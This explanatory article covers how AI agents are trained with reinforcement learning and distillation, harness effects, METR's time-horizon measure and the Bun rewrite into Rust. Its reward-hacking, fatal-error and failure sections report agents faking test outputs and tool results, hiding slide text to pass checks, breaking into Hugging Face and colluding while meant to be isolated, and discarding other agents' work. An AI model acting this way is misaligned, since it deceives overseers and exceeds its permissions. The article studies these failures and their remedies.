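The smaller models improved a lot, but the largest model's gains are within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to its stronger starting point, since it belongs to a newer series. They also trained the 9B model on 12 other datasets. Their own dataset gave the highest score on both benchmarks, though its 0.8-point lead over the next best on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is also within the margin of error.

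A model can generate its own training tasks instead of getting them from a stronger model. Qwen 3.5 9B generated and repaired 3,100 tasks, and training on them raised its Terminal-Bench Lite score to 62.0%. This can work because making a task is often easier than solving it. For example, a program can create a sudoku by removing numbers from a finished grid, which is already the solution.

### When demonstrations still help

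Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed, so developers often start with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The open project OpenThoughts-Agent collected about 100,000 trajectories for this purpose. Lambert reports that its developers ran more than 100 experiments to test each of the six stages of their data pipeline separately, and that their data produced better agents than other open datasets at every training-set size.

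Whether demonstrations help depends on the model. Qwen 3 8B, an older and weaker model, scored 5.0% on Terminal-Bench Lite, 9.1% after Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations, and 17.8% after reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning on existing collections of demonstrations lowered Qwen 3.5's scores by as much as 10 points, so the researchers skipped this stage for it. A likely reason is that the demonstrations were worse than Qwen 3.5's own attempts at the tasks.

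### Keeping training stable

Many of Ivison and colleagues' early runs collapsed after about 300 steps, partly because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch makes the ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO formula wrong even before the weights change. The researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much, and larger groups.

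Researchers were surprised to find that more reliable sandboxes could decide whether a training run collapsed at 300 steps or continued smoothly to 1,000. If a sandbox fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, a good attempt gets a reward of zero, and the model learns to avoid what it did right. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, also reports environment failures that made rewards independent of the agent's behavior.

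A run for the 9B model took one to two days on eight machines with high-end graphics processors. Six of the machines only generated attempts. Renting the sandboxes from a commercial provider would have cost about $3,150 more.

### Training at the scale of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI did the same kind of training at a much larger scale. According to codepointer, the training and evaluation of Kimi K3 used 51,219,741 sandboxes, created from about 1.5 million templates. Lambert notes that the technical report has one sentence on the reinforcement learning algorithm and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes. Some environments imitate services such as Gmail and Slack, and a single attempt can include thousands of tool calls.

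A sandbox can sit idle about 98% of the time while the model generates text. Moonshot therefore saves and pauses idle sandboxes, which takes 133 milliseconds, and resumes them in 49. Pausing also helps when attempts vary widely in length, since one may need two tool calls and another 200. Waiting for the slowest attempt in a training step would leave expensive hardware idle, so once a certain share of the attempts has finished, Moonshot pauses the rest and continues them in the next step.

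As Moonshot used more computing power for reinforcement learning, K3 scored higher in eight areas of agent work and took more steps on average. It thus learned to work for longer without being prompted to. At launch it scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though K3's score reflects all of its training, not just reinforcement learning.

### Training specialists and merging them

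An agent has to do many kinds of work, but a model trained on all of them at once can learn less about each. NVIDIA found this with its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, because as the number of environments grew, each training step included only a few attempts at each kind of task. A common solution is to train several specialists and then combine them into one model. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, for areas such as web search and terminal work. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort.

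To combine the specialists, these developers use on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, attempts a task itself. A specialist, the teacher, then computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been if it had been writing. In K3's training, the reward for a token $w_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})}{p_{\text{student}}(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})}$$

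with a limit on its size. Suppose that the student starts a refund before it has looked up the order. If it gave that call a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt, whereas here the student gets feedback on each token. And because it learns from its own attempts, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which a teacher's demonstrations might never contain.

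Lambert gives Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores after each stage. BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are hard to find on the web, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software.

| Stage | τ-bench telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | BrowseComp | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.7% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.7% | 44.5% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
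| After distillation | 92.9% | 54.0% | 44.4% | 71.7% |
| Specialist teacher | 94.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 72.5% |

Reinforcement learning on the mixture of tasks added 27 points in telecom customer service but only 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where distillation added 5.9. The gains from distillation also come indirectly from reinforcement learning, because developers use it to train the specialist models that serve as teachers. On Terminal-Bench, the final model outscored its teacher, perhaps because skills from other specialists transferred.

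### Gains that depend on the harness

During training, an agent acts through a harness, and part of what it learns may be how to use that harness. Lambert describes results from Polar, an NVIDIA system that can train a model inside any harness. NVIDIA trained the same model in two harnesses, with the same tasks and algorithm. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 3.8% to 26.4% with OpenAI's Codex harness, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% with Qwen Code.

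The large gain with Codex is therefore weak evidence that the model became better at programming. Even after training, the model solved fewer problems with Codex than it had with Qwen Code before training. It could already fix many of the bugs but had not learned to work in an unfamiliar harness.

Training in one harness can still help in others. Ivison and colleagues tested their trained 9B model on Terminal-Bench Lite with three harnesses that they had not used for training:

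| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

At least half of the gain carried over to every harness. The gain was smallest with Terminus-2, which requires the agent to send individual keystrokes to the terminal. The training harness was based on mini-SWE-agent, so the mini-SWE-agent row is a weaker test of transfer than the other two.

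Developers of large open models now vary the harness during training, because their users will run the model in many different ones. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on each kind of task with at least two harnesses. Moonshot built a harness from interchangeable parts that can reproduce Claude Code, Codex and others, and configured it differently for different groups of tasks. *LEGO-RL* runs the original harness unchanged instead of rebuilding it, and records the tokens and their probabilities as they pass between the harness and the model.

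### What changes when the tools change

If Moonshot's argument against demonstrations is right, models trained by imitation should do worse than others when tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in their OpenAgent study by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. A question might require finding a place's name from its phone number, then its location from its name. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on correct trajectories and the other with GRPO, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format.

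The researchers then changed the tools, the results or the subject and tested both models on 880 questions. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three tools where they changed one tool at a time.

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| A tool has a new name with the same meaning | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A tool has a random name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
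| A tool keeps its name, but its description rules out the old use | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| A tool returns an error that names a replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| A tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| The tools have to be used in reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The same kinds of questions, but about medical services | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The model trained by imitation relied heavily on the names of the tools. Its accuracy fell by 17 points when tools had random names but correct descriptions, compared with 5 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both models had more trouble noticing that a familiar tool's function had changed. Many of the questions didn't require the changed tool, so the effect on those that did must have been larger than the average.

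The model trained by imitation also made little use of the tools' results. It performed about the same whether a tool returned nothing or an error message naming the tool to use instead. Sometimes it invented a successful result and continued with its original plan. Its training data contained only successful calls, so it had never needed to check whether a call had worked. The other model, which had made mistakes and received error codes during training, nearly always switched to the tool the message named.

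Each model's accuracy fell by about half when the order of the lookups was reversed. In training, the models had used a place's name to find its coordinates, and the coordinates to find its phone number. In this test, the tools went from name to phone number and from phone number to coordinates. Both models often acted as if the old order still applied, although the tool descriptions stated the new one. So reinforcement learning had taught the model to read what a single tool does, but not to make a new plan from several descriptions.

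### Answers after fatal errors

Lv and colleagues also made some questions impossible to answer. In one test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The correct response was to say that the question could not be answered. The untrained model did so 12.2% of the time, but after 800 steps of imitation training it did so 0.2% of the time. In one case, the tool for calculating distances was unavailable, but the model claimed to have used it and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

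The model trained with reinforcement learning usually recognised the error. Sometimes it declined to answer, but often it made up a number. In one answer it wrote that the tool was unavailable and assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". All its training questions had an answer, and it earned no reward for admitting failure, so a guess always scored at least as well as a refusal. In the shop, an assistant with this habit might see that the payment system is down and still tell the customer that her refund is on its way.

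To fix this, the researchers altered about 30% of the training trajectories for imitation. They renamed tools, added unexpected results followed by a suitable correction, and added fatal errors followed by a refusal. After 800 steps, the model refused 99.6% of the time in the fatal-error test. For one tool whose description ruled out its old use, accuracy was 4% below its normal level, compared with 50% below without the fix. The benefit for reversed orders is less clear. The study's summary reports a drop of 10% with the fix and 28% without it, but its detailed results show a drop of 52% without it.

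Adding only the examples of fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2% but did little for the other problems. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the content of the training data rather than from imitation itself. Lv and colleagues did not try the remedy with reinforcement learning, and they used only one model, from 2024 with 7 billion weights, and a small set of tools. They repeated some of the tests with a real map service in place of one simulated tool and saw the same patterns, but larger models trained on thousands of tools may behave differently.

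### Reward hacking

Training rewards whatever passes the check, even when it isn't what the developers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. The refund without consent in the GRPO example is a simple case. A model could also learn to exploit mistakes in InstructGPT's reward model, but an agent has more ways to exploit a check because it can act on the computer where the check runs.

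Lambert gives examples from several projects. Agents in Ivison and colleagues' environments replaced test files with empty ones and faked the output of programs they were supposed to build. While being trained to design slides, the model GLM-5 learned to hide text that didn't fit so that its slides passed a check on their dimensions. Agents trained in *LEGO-RL* found shortcuts that exposed grading information.

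The remedies mostly consist of making the check harder to fool or keeping the agent away from it:

- GLM-5's developers corrected the software that displays and measures the slides, rather than the reward itself.
- NVIDIA deletes later versions of the code from the sandboxes for programming tasks and blocks access to GitHub, because the agent could otherwise look up the real solution.
- Moonshot uses one set of tests that the agent can see and another that it can't. It also judges results on a separate copy of the sandbox, and web projects that don't build or only pretend to work get no reward.

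Better checks can also make the trained model more capable. Ivison and colleagues think that their repaired tasks gave better results because the model had fewer shortcuts to learn. But developers can only close the shortcuts they find, and models also take shortcuts outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

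Training can produce unwanted habits even when the check works as intended. Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. The company attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in K3's training. An agent that stops to ask a question during such a task may never finish it, so training can favour one that decides for itself. Moonshot advises operators who need firm limits to write them into the system prompt.

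## Long runs of autonomous work (2025 and 2026)

The kettle refund took two tool calls, but rewriting a large program can take many thousands. Agents finish projects of that size, even though at 99% reliability per step, the chance of avoiding any error falls from 37% over 100 steps to 0.004% over 1,000. This calculation underestimates their chance of success because it assumes that mistakes are permanent and occur at random.

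### Mistakes that an agent can repair

Many mistakes can be undone. Code that doesn't compile produces an error message, which the agent can read before it tries again. If an agent makes a mistake at a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps and repairs a share $d$ of those mistakes, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = \big(1 - \varepsilon(1-d)\big)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $d$ at 90%, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Repair makes it feasible to run the agent for about ten times as many steps, though its success rate still falls as runs get longer.

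How many of its mistakes an agent can fix depends on what information its tools return. The model that Lv and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning did far better when an error message named a replacement tool than when the tool returned an empty result. Some mistakes also lead to more mistakes of the same kind, as when PaLM kept repeating itself in ReAct runs.

Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. The evaluator METR runs a model six times on each of its software tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

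Random mistakes would produce a very different pattern. METR estimates that GPT-5 completes half of all tasks that take an expert 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it made errors at a constant rate, it would complete 63% of 90-minute tasks and 40% of three-hour tasks. The chance of six successes in a row on any task in this range would be at most 7%, and the chance of six failures at most 5%. GPT-5's failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, probably ones with a step that it could not do at all, where running the agent again doesn't help.

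### METR's time horizon

The figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes is GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure. METR estimates it in three stages:

1. Skilled professionals, typically about four per task, attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
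2. The model attempts the same tasks without help, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines with length. When $p$ is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

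$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

For example, a model might have a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.69, which means that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 30 minutes. A business that needs its agent to succeed four times out of five could therefore rely on this model only for tasks of up to 30 minutes, a quarter of its two-hour horizon.

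In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes about five doublings, or one every four months, which roughly agrees with the report's figure even though the tasks have changed.

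METR needed new tasks because models were becoming too capable for the old ones. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates were still imprecise after this expansion. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

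Terminal-Bench is also close to its ceiling, since Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 88% on version 2.1 in July 2026. Both models already complete most of its tasks, so their scores are little help in estimating how much longer a task either could handle.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes people. A model with a horizon of 27 hours doesn't necessarily work that long, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests start with no knowledge of the project, much like a new contractor, so an employee who knows the code would need less than 27 hours for a 27-hour task.

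The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the speed of growth is much better established than any single model's horizon.

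Some doublings of the horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects comparisons between older models more than the recent figures, and the researchers do not dispute the exponential trend.

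The more important limits concern the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole. In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning could explain part of this difference, since it works best where a program can check the answer.

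In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do in their jobs. None of the models met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks models can reliably complete in actual use are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. From data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, Naam estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's chart.

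Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The 26.7-hour figure is estimated from another index of AI capability, and METR's own 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be shorter. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio drops from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete as asked. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and METR's own results on messy tasks give reason to expect a gap.

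### Half a million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, shows what long runs can achieve when the result is easy to check. Bun's developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes. Rust's compiler catches most mistakes of this kind. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. He described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun.

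The human work took few hours but was important. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old code's structure, then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. After a trial with three files, the agents began on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read their output for problems. On finding one, Sumner had Claude change the procedure that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. At the end, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program and decided to adopt the new version.

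Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. The finished program passed Bun's entire existing test suite on six platforms, and the agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner knows of 19 bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version.

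Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That doesn't give Claude a time horizon of three years, because METR doesn't count work as one long task if people could easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, are still one-hour tasks, and much of the translation could be split up by file. The old program also defined the correct behavior of the new one, and the tests, written in TypeScript, worked for both, so the project started with a more complete specification than most do.

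### Summaries and notes

A long run produces more text than a model can keep in its context. Because the harness sends the whole history again at every step, the amount of reading also grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds $c$ tokens, the model reads

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps. At 500 tokens per step, a run of 1,000 steps ends with a context of 500,000 tokens, after the model has read 250 million. In the Bun project, Claude read about 113 tokens for each one it wrote. The server had already processed and stored 92% of what it read, which made those tokens cheaper but didn't free any space in the context.

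Many harnesses therefore summarise the run when the context is nearly full. The harness prompts the model for a summary, then starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and perhaps the latest messages. In the example above, a 5,000-token summary every 200 steps would keep the context below about 105,000 tokens and reduce the total reading to 54 million. But the model has to judge what will matter later, and if it leaves out a detail the agent needs, the agent has to find it again or continue without it.

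Files can preserve such details. Before the Bun translation began, Claude wrote one file with the rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust and another that recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Every agent worked from these two files, so the agents didn't need to share a context or repeat the analysis. A file helps an agent only if the agent opens it, so harnesses or prompts usually point to the important ones.

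Some long runs need little of this. An agent that trains machine-learning models may spend most of a day waiting for programs to finish and write relatively little text. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) points out that such a run does not necessarily use many tokens, and that models with context windows of a million tokens are now affordable.

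### Tests and separate reviewers

Notes don't prevent mistakes, so long runs also need regular checks. The agents in the Bun project first translated the files, then fixed the compiler's errors, then got individual commands to run, and finally fixed failing tests until none were left. Each check shows the agent mistakes it had missed, so it can repair a larger share of them.

Sumner also had at least two other copies of Claude review each piece of code. Each reviewer saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library and then released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the fault before it reached the finished program.

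Neither kind of check caught everything. One line of the translation did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from released builds, so the feature worked in the developers' builds but failed for users.

### Dividing work among agents

Running agents in parallel saves time and gives each one a smaller context, but a model has to learn when dividing a task is worthwhile. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained a model to do this. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator model can create subagents, give each a part of the task and combine their results.

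Only the orchestrator learns during this training, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. If all of them learned together, a wrong final answer would not reveal whether the orchestrator had divided the task badly or a subagent had done its part badly. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last part scores the result of the whole task. During training, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gradually fall to zero, so that in the end only this score counts.

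Moonshot AI also limits the length of a run, which it measures in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents that need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps, although the agents take 78 in total. Splitting the longest job into two of 20 steps reduces the count to 21, while splitting any of the others instead leaves it at 41. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide work evenly.

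In searches that have to collect many separate items, Agent Swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, according to its developer. The developer also reported that its F1 score, which combines the share of required items found with the share of found items that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The speed-up measures only waiting time, and a swarm can still use more computing power than one agent would.

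### How much the harness contributes

Summaries, reviewers and orchestrators are all part of the harness. Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much of an agent's success comes from the harness by changing it while keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same. They used MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions in which an agent can earn medals based on how its results compare with human entries. Such tests of harnesses are rare because they are expensive. Three 24-hour runs on each of the benchmark's 75 tasks take 5,400 hours on a graphics processor.

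The researchers first compared two ways of using a model. In one, the model received a description of the task and data and had to reply with a complete program. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error. In the other, the model could open files and run commands itself. This access made the largest difference in the study, and leading models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 gained the most.

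More elaborate additions made little difference. Different strategies for choosing which earlier solution to improve gave similar results with GLM 5.2. A single session that ran for the full 24 hours, with the model deciding what to try next, won more medals than any of the strategies directed by the harness. Brilliantov and colleagues then added more agents to this single session and tested the variants on 14 tasks:

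| Setup | Human entries beaten, on average | Runs that earned a medal |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| One session that can create subagents | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8% | 52.4% |
| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 58.9% | 33.3% |

None of the additions performed significantly better than a single session, and the sessions that exchanged messages did clearly worse. The results probably differ from Agent Swarm's because collecting facts about many separate items is easy to divide, whereas the three sessions here worked on one problem and competed for the same graphics processor. Moonshot AI had also trained its orchestrator specifically to delegate.

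The single session matched or beat four published harnesses with every leading model tested, both in competitions and on a second benchmark of open research problems. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one elaborate harness scored higher on average than the single session, but the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that strong models have learned in training the habits that once had to come from a harness, while weaker models may still need one.

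The harness still matters. It provides the access to files and commands, and the single session also had tools for running jobs in the background and checking the remaining time. Lewis found that harness settings had a large effect when the context window was small and managing the context mattered more. A model can also fail in a harness it has not learned to use, as NVIDIA found when it ran a model with Codex. For long work on a clear problem, though, a stronger model now seems to help more than a more complicated harness.

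### How long runs fail

An agent can lose track of unfinished work during a long run. During the Bun translation, one agent set the size of a memory block to a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, but none did. The original size was 2,048, so the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and large projects crashed. The comment was still in the code, but no agent went back to it, and no test covered the case.

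Agents can also stop too soon and report success. The model that Lv and colleagues trained by imitation almost never admitted that a broken tool had made a task impossible. In longer work, a more common problem may be that an agent honestly misjudges its results. Brilliantov and colleagues had GLM 5.2 produce many independent solutions and submit the one that looked best in its own tests. Compared with human entries, its choice ranked 6.8 percentage points lower than its best solution would have. The loss was only 1.9 points in the single long session, probably because the agent tested all its attempts in the same way. Among the three sessions that exchanged messages, the best solutions would have earned medals in 53.0% of runs, but the ones the agents chose earned them in only 33.3%.

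A model can also appear to succeed by cheating. METR therefore searches its records for runs in which the model exploited the scoring, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR publishes a time horizon. For the same reason, Sumner checked that the tests were not being skipped.

Other failures come from actions that nobody asked for. Two minutes after all the agents in the Bun project started, one ran a command that set aside every uncommitted change in the shared folder. Another restored the changes, and a third discarded them. Each command might have been reasonable for an agent working alone, but it affected the other agents' work. Sumner changed the agents' instructions to forbid such commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

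Agents can also coordinate in harmful ways. METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated and worked together. An instruction may be enough to stop agents from accidentally disrupting each other, but an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce it outside the model, through permissions on the accounts, files and networks the agents can use.
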